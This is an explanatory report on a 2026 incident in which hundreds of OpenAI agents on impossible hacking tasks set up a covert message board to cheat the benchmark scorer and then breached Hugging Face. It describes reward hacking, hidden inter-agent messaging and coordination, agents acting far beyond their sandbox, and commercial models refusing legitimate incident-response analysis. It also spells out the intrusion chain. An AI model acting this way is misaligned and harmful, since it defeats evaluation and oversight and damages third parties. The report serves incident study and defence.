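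Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. In the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she argues that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have intellectual property to protect.

METR concedes part of the criticism in its report. It says it knew that a report like this might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the report says so. It praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data on request, and calls the arrangement a strong precedent.

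The critics are right that OpenAI had more control than the subject of an independent inquiry normally has, but their criticism applies mostly to what the report leaves out. OpenAI did not stop METR from publishing the finding that its first selection of transcripts missed most of the activity, or many details that reflect badly on its models. The report is good evidence about what the agents wrote to each other in one week, but it cannot show why OpenAI's training produced models that behaved this way.

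### A request for help

The board that most agents used began with one agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its ExploitGym task, which was to attack a decompression program. While searching the package server for anything useful, it found that it could create folders there. About seven hours later, it had concluded that the task was impossible.

By then it had also noticed traces of other agents fetching packages from the same server. It wrote in its chain of thought, "Could communicate via cache names!" The cache was the part of the server that stored copies of packages. Late on 8 July, it created a folder and used the folder's name to ask for ideas, because the flaw had "no consumer", meaning no other part of the program used the faulty data.

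The message was so short that a person would have struggled to understand it, but other agents searching the same server for the same reason understood such messages at once. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", on finding it. METR suggests that the agents understood the messages because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

PHASEONE10841 did not realise that it had started the board and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Other agents had in fact set up a smaller board elsewhere on the server about five hours earlier, without its knowledge, and agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other OpenAI agents had used a German wiki for the same purpose earlier in the year. OpenAI's agents thus already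 tended to message each other before the July board.

### The handover to a coordinator

The next morning, about ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task introduced itself on the board. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI removed part of its name. It had a much larger budget, so it could work for much longer. It asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes and offered to collaborate and give credit.

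PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a compressed file in several pieces. It also explained the group's most useful discovery, a way to work out the flags without attacking anything, but said the scorer would reject flags obtained that way. This belief was the group's biggest mistake, as OpenAI had left that check out.

The successor thought there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began dividing up the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, most of them about making a cheat look legitimate to the scorer. On 9 July, it sent roughly 20% of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted the successor's assignments often passed parts of them on to others. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to the successor.

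No person had put this agent in charge, and it could not force the others to obey. METR notes that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, which makes this plausible, but METR did not investigate the connection.

The successor also did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE10841 had prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July, and other agents did most of the coordinating once the attack began. By 11 July, the successor's share of assignments had fallen to about 5%. Sol picked out eleven other agents as the attack's main coordinators, so the group never depended on one leader.

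### From 53 agents to about 1,200

The board grew quickly overnight and then much further as OpenAI started more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

| Time | Agents that had taken part | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 | 1,188, not counting files |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 | 1,953, not counting files |
| End of 13 July | about 1,200 | more than 70,000, counting files |

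Traffic peaked on 11 July, when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack in all. METR looked separately at 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. More than 90% of them took part, though some may have only briefly.

This does not mean that nine out of ten OpenAI agents would have attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority ever used the board. Those that did had usually received an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat, so they had already shown they were willing to break the rules before anyone mentioned Hugging Face.

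Both models used the board. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the fuller set, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR does not say how many runs OpenAI started with each, so these figures cannot show which model was more likely to join.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The coordinators of the attack had all stopped by then. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that a process outside the agents' control ended the runs. Most of the group had therefore stopped before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Another wave of agents rediscovered the board after that date. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas on the package server that agents had used for messages.

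### What the messages were for

In most of the traffic, agents shared information or asked each other for help. METR sorted the messages and files from 7 to 13 July as follows.

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans and holds | 3,810 |
| Automated reports | 3,115 |

METR classified only about 5% of the messages as coordination, so the board looks more like an internet forum than a chain of command. The true share is probably higher, because METR sorted messages by their opening words, and an assignment that began like a reply would count as information. At least one assignment from the successor began that way.

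Each entry on the board was a folder name, which can hold only a short text, so agents shared files by cutting them into numbered pieces and posting each piece as a separate entry. The 5,161 files took up about 970,000 entries, an average of nearly 190 each. METR could reassemble about three-quarters of the files it identified in its copy of the board. The files included programs that let an agent reproduce another's work without repeating the research behind it.

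### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

The board became hard to read as it filled up. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a folder as its personal mailbox, explaining that the full list of messages had reached 14 megabytes. No other agent wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, set up its own and asked its peers to leave replies there. An agent working on the same task did so, and others later copied the arrangement. One of the later mailboxes collected 124 entries.

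Agents also needed ways to avoid interfering with each other's work. They used a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone and a "veto" to object to a plan. An agent could also be the "owner" of a file or task, which meant that others should not change it without permission. The package server did not enforce these rules, so they worked only when agents chose to follow them.

The runs often worked together. One team had placed an altered, easier version of a target program on the package server. The file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another member of the team had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, then announced a countdown for objections. When none came, it uploaded the copy. The owner later returned and thanked it.

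The board had no login, so any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had posted as another agent by mistake and set off an unwanted action. Soon afterwards, agents began to use digital signatures, a standard way to prove who wrote a message. The sender creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can use the published key to check that a message came from the holder of the secret one. In a little over two hours, 19 agents published keys, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages.

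These signatures could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender was who it claimed to be. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Where coordination broke down

The rules failed when agents were in a hurry. One agent proposed a risky step and said it would go ahead unless another objected within about 40 seconds. Nobody replied in time, so it went ahead. Another agent found that someone had overwritten its files despite a hold. It suspected the culprit was reckless or hostile and rushed to undo the change before the wrong program ran.

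Sharing information also spread bad guesses. OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's container, which returned the sandbox and the agent's memory to an earlier state. The agents wanted to predict these resets because they hoped one would load an altered target. On 9 July, an agent announced that resets came at regular intervals and told others to prepare for the next one. Other agents soon pointed out that its prediction had failed. Another agent later made a similar forecast, also wrong, from only two waves of resets and persuaded several agents to speed up their plans.

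METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time, but says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Many agents worked on replacing target programs, a plan that METR thinks may never have been workable. By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer, although OpenAI's setup had never required one.

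### Why some agents risked their own task

An agent's run normally ends when it submits its answer, so an agent working alone could not test how the scorer handles that answer. With the message board, an agent could leave behind a small program that would report to the others after its run had ended. METR calls these programs trip-wires. They could not help the agent that set them, and a fault in one could interrupt the scoring and make it fail.

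The successor to PHASEONE10841 turned this into an organised project. It appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. Early on 11 July, after at least a dozen agents had contributed suggestions and code, one volunteer's trip-wire revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

Other experiments risked ending the runs of the agents that tried them. On 9 July, one agent urged another to try to force a container reset, although this could permanently end the second agent's run. The second agent announced the test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. That evening, an agent called off a different experiment after several of the agents that had volunteered for it stopped responding. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the experiment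 was called off, but it did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

Many volunteers believed they had little to lose. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next. One such agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance of success. Others pressed it to go ahead, and it agreed, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

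Social pressure also played a part. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take down its own target program in one experiment but then tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent reminded KAM1196A that it was poisoned and that the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" favored going ahead. It apparently decided to keep its promise, though METR could not confirm that it did.

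METR describes this behaviour as altruism towards peers. The term fits the agents that set trip-wires, since some of them wrote that they would gain nothing and wanted to help the others. It fits less well where an agent had calculated that its own chance was nearly worthless. The agent that invented the trip-wire also weighed its own chance, but it still thought it could pass, so it decided that its trip-wire was too great a risk and deleted it minutes before submitting.

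### How the group looked from outside

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it described "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" but attributed the whole campaign to one "autonomous agent framework". The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that, before METR's report, the attack was thought to involve only one or two agents.

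The two descriptions are compatible because each side saw different evidence. Each agent had its own sandbox, so Hugging Face was right that the attack came from a large number of sandboxes. But most of Hugging Face's evidence came from the hijacked application at Modal, where many agents worked. The agents also used the same stolen credentials and copied each other's programs. Without access to the message board or the chains of thought, Hugging Face could easily have mistaken hundreds of agents for one attacker with many machines.

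OpenAI's software started the agents, but they organised the attack among themselves. Hugging Face was therefore wrong to suppose that a single system ran the whole campaign. The description "short-lived" is also only partly accurate, because many of the agents ran for several days. Hugging Face may have been seeing the temporary connections through which the agents sent requests, which lasted much less time than the agents did.

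## The intrusion into Hugging Face, 10 to 13 July

Hugging Face and OpenAI have each reconstructed the intrusion from their own records. Hugging Face's main account is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July. In an animated replay of the same data, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, the company counts 17,613 actions over five days.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, breaks that total down by day. The agents took 3,779 of the actions on 9 July, before they entered Hugging Face, and 1,135 on 10 July. They took 7,677 on 11 July, when they broke in, then 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. These figures probably undercount the activity, because they come mostly from the hijacked application at Modal, and agents could also reach Hugging Face through OpenAI's package server.

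The two companies broadly agree on the order of events. In the table below, the times of 19:53 and 22:43 come from noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, and the others come from OpenAI.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained | Weakness that allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 working tokens belonging to users of the site | Someone had left the tokens in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Confidential settings and credentials from a production server | A check on where datasets could load data from did not cover the server's own files |
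| 11 July, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a production server | The server carried out instructions hidden in a dataset's settings |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Full control of the machine the server ran on | Credentials within the server's reach also opened the machine |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Administrator rights over groups of internal machines | A setup error had given a shared account far too many rights |
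| 12 July, 17:28 | A private benchmark file, copied into OpenAI's own test environment | The agents could forge access tokens with a stolen key |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Four private code repositories | A key to the company's private network was among the stolen credentials |

### Leaked tokens, 10 July

On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the message board, found a dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another AI model's attempts at CyberGym tasks. The dataset's owner approved each reader by hand. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for the site, and the next morning an agent called 38148c found the tokens. It posted them on the board for others to use.

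The tokens did not give the agents access to any of Hugging Face's internal systems, and the agents made little progress for the rest of the day. According to METR, they applied for access to restricted datasets and received it for a few, while other applications went unanswered. Hugging Face turned some agents away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Agents also tried to open their own accounts. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation published on 25 September, reports that they tried to build programs to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. OpenAI has found no sign that they created an account.

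However, the tokens did let agents upload datasets, which Hugging Face's production servers would then open.

### From reading files to running commands, 11 July

Hugging Face opens uploaded datasets with programs called workers. It restricted the outside addresses from which a dataset could load data, but noze reports that the restriction did not cover files on the worker itself. Early on 11 July, 38148c uploaded a dataset that exploited this gap. When the site generated a preview, the worker returned its own confidential settings as if they were part of the data.

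Less than half an hour later, working credentials for Hugging Face and its cloud storage were on the message board. Other agents repeated the method and began downloading private datasets. One used a shared credential and a website screenshot service to obtain another pair of cloud credentials, which it read from the image. METR found that about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when 38148c made its discovery. Hundreds more joined around midday.

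Until that afternoon, the agents could read files but not run programs. One agent then found that a dataset's settings could make a worker run a command, but did not try it. Soon afterwards, at 16:07, an agent called JAN183411 ran a command this way. Another agent had meanwhile found a separate flaw that made a worker leak a small part of its memory.

The agents then turned this method into a tool for controlling many workers at once. They left instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and the hijacked workers collected them and put the results in the same dataset. According to noze, the agents never set up their own server during the campaign. They relied on public services that companies have little reason to block. By the end, agents had run commands on 41 production workers.

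### Administrator access within 13 hours

Hugging Face runs its workers on clusters, which are groups of machines managed by one control system. A worker has limited rights within its cluster, so the agents needed other credentials to get further. By 19:53 they had full control of one machine, and according to noze they then installed copies of their own program that restarted themselves on eleven machines. Between about 19:30 and 21:10 they also found a key to the company's source code, a key to its VPN (the private network that connects its staff and machines) and a working token for its internal messaging system.

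The agents' largest single gain came from a credential for a service that manages access to the clusters. noze reports that a setup mistake had given the credential's account full administrator rights on several clusters. OpenAI places the theft "shortly before midnight", about an hour later than noze does. It says the immediate result was that an agent used the credential to list about 54 possible destinations and gained administrator-equivalent but read-only access to one cluster. The descriptions of access may differ because Hugging Face could see everything the account was allowed to do, whereas OpenAI was tracing what its agents did with it.

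Early on 12 July, agents went beyond reading and started a program in a second cluster, with full access to the machine it ran on, and another program in a third. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrator and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. If noze's time is correct, they had the most important credential after just over six and a half hours. Hugging Face noted in its first disclosure that this spread happened over a weekend.

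noze concludes that the chain "broke on identities, not on code". It argues that three ordinary mistakes turned a limited break-in into a serious one: the over-privileged account, the VPN key and a readable key for signing access tokens. This is largely right about what happened after the first command. But the agents would not have reached any of those credentials without the flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets.

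### Private files and source code, 12 and 13 July

After the mass stop at about 01:30 on 12 July, a much smaller group of agents carried out the rest of the intrusion, including most of the copying that OpenAI gives times for.

Some of the remaining agents copied stored credentials from Hugging Face's clusters, encrypted them and left them in public places for other agents to download and decrypt. One agent downloaded a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Agents also stole the key that Hugging Face used to sign some of its internal access tokens, which let them make their own tokens instead of having to find them. An agent working from the application at Modal used a forged token to copy a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. A few hours later, at 17:28, an agent brought the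 same file into OpenAI's test environment through the package server.

That afternoon, agents collected more credentials from workers in four regions of the public cloud. These gave access to databases, the messaging system and the source code, and included dozens of keys to outside companies' services. By then the agents held every type of token the messaging system used. Swarm traces reports that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack, a workplace chat service, for information about their test.

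Late in the evening, agents connected the hijacked application at Modal to Hugging Face's VPN, so that the application appeared on the network as one of the company's own machines. According to noze, the agents could then contact 181 other devices. The connection also got them past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code. Shortly before one o'clock on 13 July, they copied four private repositories. They took the complete version history of one of them, along with encrypted data from the same internal project. OpenAI calls this last step "large-scale exfiltration".

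Later that day, agents altered a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to change a program. The request triggered Hugging Face's automated tests, which ran the agents' code, and that code sent a signal back to the agents. This was potentially one of the most dangerous moments of the intrusion, because malicious code that gets into a company's software can spread to everyone who uses it. OpenAI reports that the request was closed and the altered copy deleted before anything reached a release.

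Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and asked Modal to close the hijacked application to them. The last action in Hugging Face's logs was at 14:14 UTC. Transcripts that METR read show some agents encountering the change. One took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another concluded that its token was now invalid and said so on the message board.

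### What Hugging Face lost and what it did not

Besides the 41 workers, the four repositories and the benchmark files, the agents obtained credentials for much of the company's internal infrastructure, including its VPN, several cloud environments and its production databases. These credentials allowed more access than the agents are known to have used. For example, noze reports that they read the internal database behind the dataset service but never wrote to it.

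Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had rebuilt the compromised machines and begun replacing credentials, including some it had no evidence the intruders had taken. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. The company may have rebuilt some machines as a precaution, so the agents did not necessarily control that much of it.

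Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces that its users rely on. It also checked the software it distributes. According to noze, the published packages and container images matched their expected digital fingerprints, and a review found no unauthorised changes in the source code. The source code finding must refer to changes that remained, because the agents did alter a private repository before the draft was closed. The finding about public datasets does not cover what the agents added to the site. They uploaded malicious datasets, created repositories and used public ones to store stolen data.

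On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customers' data. On 27 July, it reported that they had opened only the five datasets linked to the hacking benchmarks. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the only customer records they read were "operational metadata tied to search queries against the dataset server". Such records can show what users searched for, but not the contents of their files.

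OpenAI's August report says that agents read further rows from private datasets, but it doesn't name the datasets. The two accounts are compatible if those rows came from the five datasets that Hugging Face had counted. Agents also harmed users in a way that the total leaves out, by acting in the names of people whose tokens they had found.

Hugging Face's conclusions depend on what its logs recorded. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that "No bulk extraction appeared in the reviewed logs" does not mean that no data left. Some data did leave, since OpenAI confirms the theft of source code and benchmark files. noze mentions the absence of bulk extraction in connection with the internal database, so this finding does not contradict OpenAI's description of large-scale copying from cloud storage.

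*Swarm traces* shows how much of the attack remained visible elsewhere. Its investigators include three people from the startup Parse, whose product OpenAI agents had tried to use in June. They found that agents had split their programs into fragments and stored them in almost a million links on a public link-shortening site. By following the links from one fragment to the next, the investigators reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other pieces of data, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials.

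Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence, and considered it a duplicate of what it already had. It also confirmed that it had revoked the credentials in July. The company knew the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this set of links, which stayed public for more than two months. The discovery supports Hugging Face's account of the attack but shows that the company had not found every place where the agents left its data.

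### The division of work between the two models

METR estimates that 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's share is higher in METR's main set of transcripts, where 1,074 came from the research model and 122, or about 10%, from Sol. The shares differ because the transcripts cover all agents linked to the message board, and such an agent could have read or written messages about its own task without ever touching Hugging Face.

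METR's percentages imply that about 665 of the roughly 700 attackers ran on the research model and about 35 on Sol. If nearly all the attackers are in the main set of transcripts, about 60% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30% of Sol's. These are rough estimates from rounded figures. The difference does not show that Sol was more reluctant, because its agents may have started at different times or had smaller budgets, and an agent whose run ended on 10 July had no chance to join.

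Neither figure measures how much each model contributed, since an agent that found a new way in counts the same as one that made a single request. OpenAI's account of individual actions is more useful here. It attributes the main chain of the intrusion to the research model, from reading the workers' files to retrieving private data and entering the cloud, code and messaging systems. It confirms a much shorter list for Sol:

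- One agent checked that exposed Hugging Face user credentials worked and created a new repository on the site.
- Another repeated the attack that made a worker run commands, on a different worker from the one first affected. It obtained temporary credentials and limited information about the machine.
- One used a worker's credential to copy a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one.
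- One took a production credential from the message board and read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models.
- At "Organization 1", a company that OpenAI does not name, an agent used a customer's exposed credentials to add a new label to an existing store of software.

Sol agents also took part in discussions on the message board. OpenAI's list contains only confirmed actions, so it may be incomplete. METR's estimate implies that more Sol agents joined than the few described here.

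On this evidence, Sol mostly used methods and credentials that were already in circulation. These were not enough for the agent that attacked a worker, because Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider information and stored secrets. Agents on the research model found other credentials and went on to control whole machines. Even so, Sol, which OpenAI was selling to the public, had executed commands on another company's production server while running without its usual filters. OpenAI named Sol first when it announced the incident on 21 July, and explained only later how unequal the two models' roles had been.

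### Modal's customer, Organization 1 and other services

The hijacked application, which Modal's customer was using to run CyberGym tasks, accepted programs for testing without a login. The agents used this to gain full control of the application's container. They could then use the container to run scripts, send requests to Hugging Face when direct access from OpenAI's environment was blocked, and pass the results to one another.

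Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree about when the takeover began. According to noze's report of Hugging Face's logs, agents were running commands with full rights at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first command to 08:30 and full rights to 11:34. Hugging Face's time is plausible because, according to OpenAI's timeline, instructions for the attack were on the message board by 03:32. OpenAI may have missed the earliest attempts, or the companies may be counting different events.

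When Modal said its own platform was not compromised, it was referring to the barriers between its customers. The agents still controlled one customer's application, which made that customer a victim of the attack. OpenAI's report does not identify the customer or describe any losses.

Organization 1 runs a service on which developers store and share software. On 9 July, the agents found a password or similar credential for one customer's account in a public archive of pasted text, and they used the account until 13 July. They stored other credentials there, along with responses from the systems they were attacking and programs to use against both Hugging Face and OpenAI's package server. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the misuse of this account. Organization 1 is probably Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made containers, though OpenAI has not named it. Docker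 Hub fits OpenAI's description, and the agents uploaded vulnerable software there, according to Swarm traces.

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI had listed four accounts on four services, not counting Hugging Face, that agents entered with publicly exposed credentials during the incident. The agents used one to relay requests and prepare attacks, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The first two uses resemble those of the application at Modal and the account at Organization 1, but OpenAI does not match the four accounts to the cases in its August report. OpenAI also mentioned a few accounts that agents had entered during other tests.

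The agents also used many other websites, such as those for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots. OpenAI reports that neither these services nor any accounts on them were compromised. Their operators unknowingly carried part of the attack, and the links that *Swarm traces* found were still online in September.

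## How Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion

A large website produces more security alerts than its staff can read, and most are harmless. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its alerts. One odd login or file request usually means little, but several related ones may mean a break-in. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that "the correlation of those signals" had exposed the intrusion. noze reports that the signals came from several layers of Hugging Face's defences, including software that monitors running programs and a system that collects logs from many machines.

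### Why the response was slow

Two summaries of Hugging Face's technical timeline explain the delay differently. According to noze, the security systems failed to connect the signals during the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the systems connected the signals but did not raise the alert's severity or page the staff on call. Hatagale's version fits Hugging Face's own account better. The company says that connecting the signals exposed the intrusion, and one of its fixes ensures that a serious alert pages someone within minutes, "any day of the week".

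The agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that staff began to act on Monday 13 July. Neither noze nor Hatagale gives a time for the first alert or the first human response. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that Monday, almost 58 hours after a server first disclosed credentials and 46 hours after an agent first ran a command on a server.

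Some of the worst losses came late in that period. The agents did not copy the source code until the early hours of Monday, so paging staff on Saturday night or Sunday might have prevented the theft, if the systems had connected the signals by then.

The early signs were also weak. Rob T. Lee writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that each of the agents' first probes fell below the level at which an alert goes to a person. Lee co-wrote the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance published with input from Hugging Face. Lee recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials and imitation servers. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so a single attempt to use one is a strong warning, and agents have trouble telling decoys from real systems.

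The agents also did little that would have caused an outage and alerted staff. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, is quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) as saying that they sent every destructive request to the company's cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates a command without carrying it out.

Hatagale, who writes for the security testing company SecureLayer7, suggests that other companies use Hugging Face's records of the attack to test their own alarms. They could count how many of the intruders' actions it takes to set off an alarm, and check whether ordinary work sets one off too.

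### Reconstructing the attack

While it was shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the hijacked application at Modal, according to the timeline summary that Schneier quotes. It then used its own AI agents to put more than 17,000 recorded events in order, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from misleading traces. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

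The later figure of about 17,600 almost certainly refers to the same log. It is the number of attacker actions that Hugging Face could recover, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to the last one on 13 July. These actions include commands that agents ran on the hijacked application and programs that agents submitted to it for testing. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups.

The figure therefore counts actions, not agents or successful break-ins. Many of the actions were preparations. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 failed, and Hatagale counts only 56 that moved data out. The disclosure of 16 July also mentions "tens of thousands" of automated actions, a phrase that Axios repeated. This may be an estimate for the whole attack, including actions that Hugging Face could not recover, or just a loose description of the log.

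Many of the records were unreadable at first because the agents had split up, compressed and scrambled the material they moved. According to noze, a simple text search found only about a quarter of the secrets in the logs. The agents had left the scrambling key in those same logs, and once the analysis recovered it, Hugging Face could find about four times as many. This was probably the most valuable result of the analysis, because a company that doesn't know which credentials it has lost must either replace all of them or risk leaving some that still work.

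The agents also scattered code from hacking benchmarks across Hugging Face's machines, and some of it looked like a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the team struggled to tell the benchmark code from a real rootkit and rebuilt any system it had doubts about. Lee gives this as the reason the company rebuilt so much of its infrastructure.

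Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that its analysis had filtered out "decoy activity". Some of this may have been leftover benchmark code, although the word "decoy" suggests deliberate deception. Lee says the agents produced large amounts of false evidence "without meaning to", and argues that rebuilding from clean copies is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that may never have existed.

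When the timeline came out, noze noted that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed it. OpenAI wrote on 29 July that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it check what its models had done in both companies' networks. Those advisers were working with OpenAI, so they were not independent either. However, OpenAI's records broadly match Hugging Face's account.

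### Refusals by commercial models

The analysis agents ran on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

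Hugging Face did not name the models at first, and Willison guessed that they came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The 27 July timeline named only Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze, their safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Hugging Face used a version compressed by Nvidia and ran it on its own machines. A second advantage of this was that neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials in it had to leave the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. In its disclosure, however, the company credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis and does not identify the model that sorts its alerts.

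The refusals therefore probably did not give the agents much more time inside Hugging Face. The team was already shutting the agents out when it retrieved the logs from Modal, and the failure to page staff had come earlier. The refusals may have delayed the search for stolen credentials, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the length of any delay.

### Should defenders run their own models?

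Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they are attacked. An attacker can take weeks to find a model that cooperates, or a way around its safeguards, while a defender may have to find one during an emergency. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) followed on 20 July with a guide to setting up such a model. noze recommends that companies name the model in their emergency plans. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns more generally that tools for investigating attacks may not work on real attack material.

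Others had similar complaints. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models slow defenders down while attackers face no such limits. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests. In one case, Fable's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for weaknesses, even though this is a routine check that needs no stolen credentials or live attack code.

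Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this advice, because open models are a large part of what its site offers. However, ExploitGym's developers had run into the same obstacle with OpenAI's classifiers in May, even though OpenAI was cooperating with them.

Running a large model is also harder for a small company than for Hugging Face, which has the hardware and the staff. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough, or whether companies without expensive servers were helpless. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. That may make the hardware affordable, but a company would still need people who know how to set up the model and check its conclusions.

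Commercial providers still have reason to keep their safeguards, despite the case for local models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. If a provider accepted every request from someone who claimed to be investigating a break-in, attackers would make the same claim. Open models already carry this risk, because the openness that helped Hugging Face is equally useful to attackers. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that safeguards barely impeded its hacking tests of GLM-5.2.

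Trusted-access programmes relax some safeguards for users whose identity the provider has checked and whom it has approved. ExploitGym's developers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes. Hugging Face does not say in its disclosure whether it had applied to one.

Lee doubts that special permission is enough, writing, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The objection is convincing if a company applies only after an attack has begun, but less so if it already has approval and has tested that access on realistic material. Even then, the company would have to send the attackers' data, possibly including its own stolen passwords, to an outside provider.

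Anthropic has since dealt with part of this concern. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported in September that the company had introduced a system for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data. The data still has to reach Anthropic.

Commercial models have also become less restrictive. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. This should help with routine security work, but it doesn't show that the model would accept thousands of records from a real attack. Companies therefore still have good reason to keep a tested model of their own, even if they have trusted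 access.

### Repairs and advice to users

By 16 July, Hugging Face had fixed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in. It had also removed their programs from its clusters, tightened the rules on which programs could start there, and revoked the credentials it knew they had taken. According to noze, Hugging Face also cut its workers off from the cloud service that issues credentials to machines, which the agents had used to get beyond the first worker. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found, but Willison notes that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

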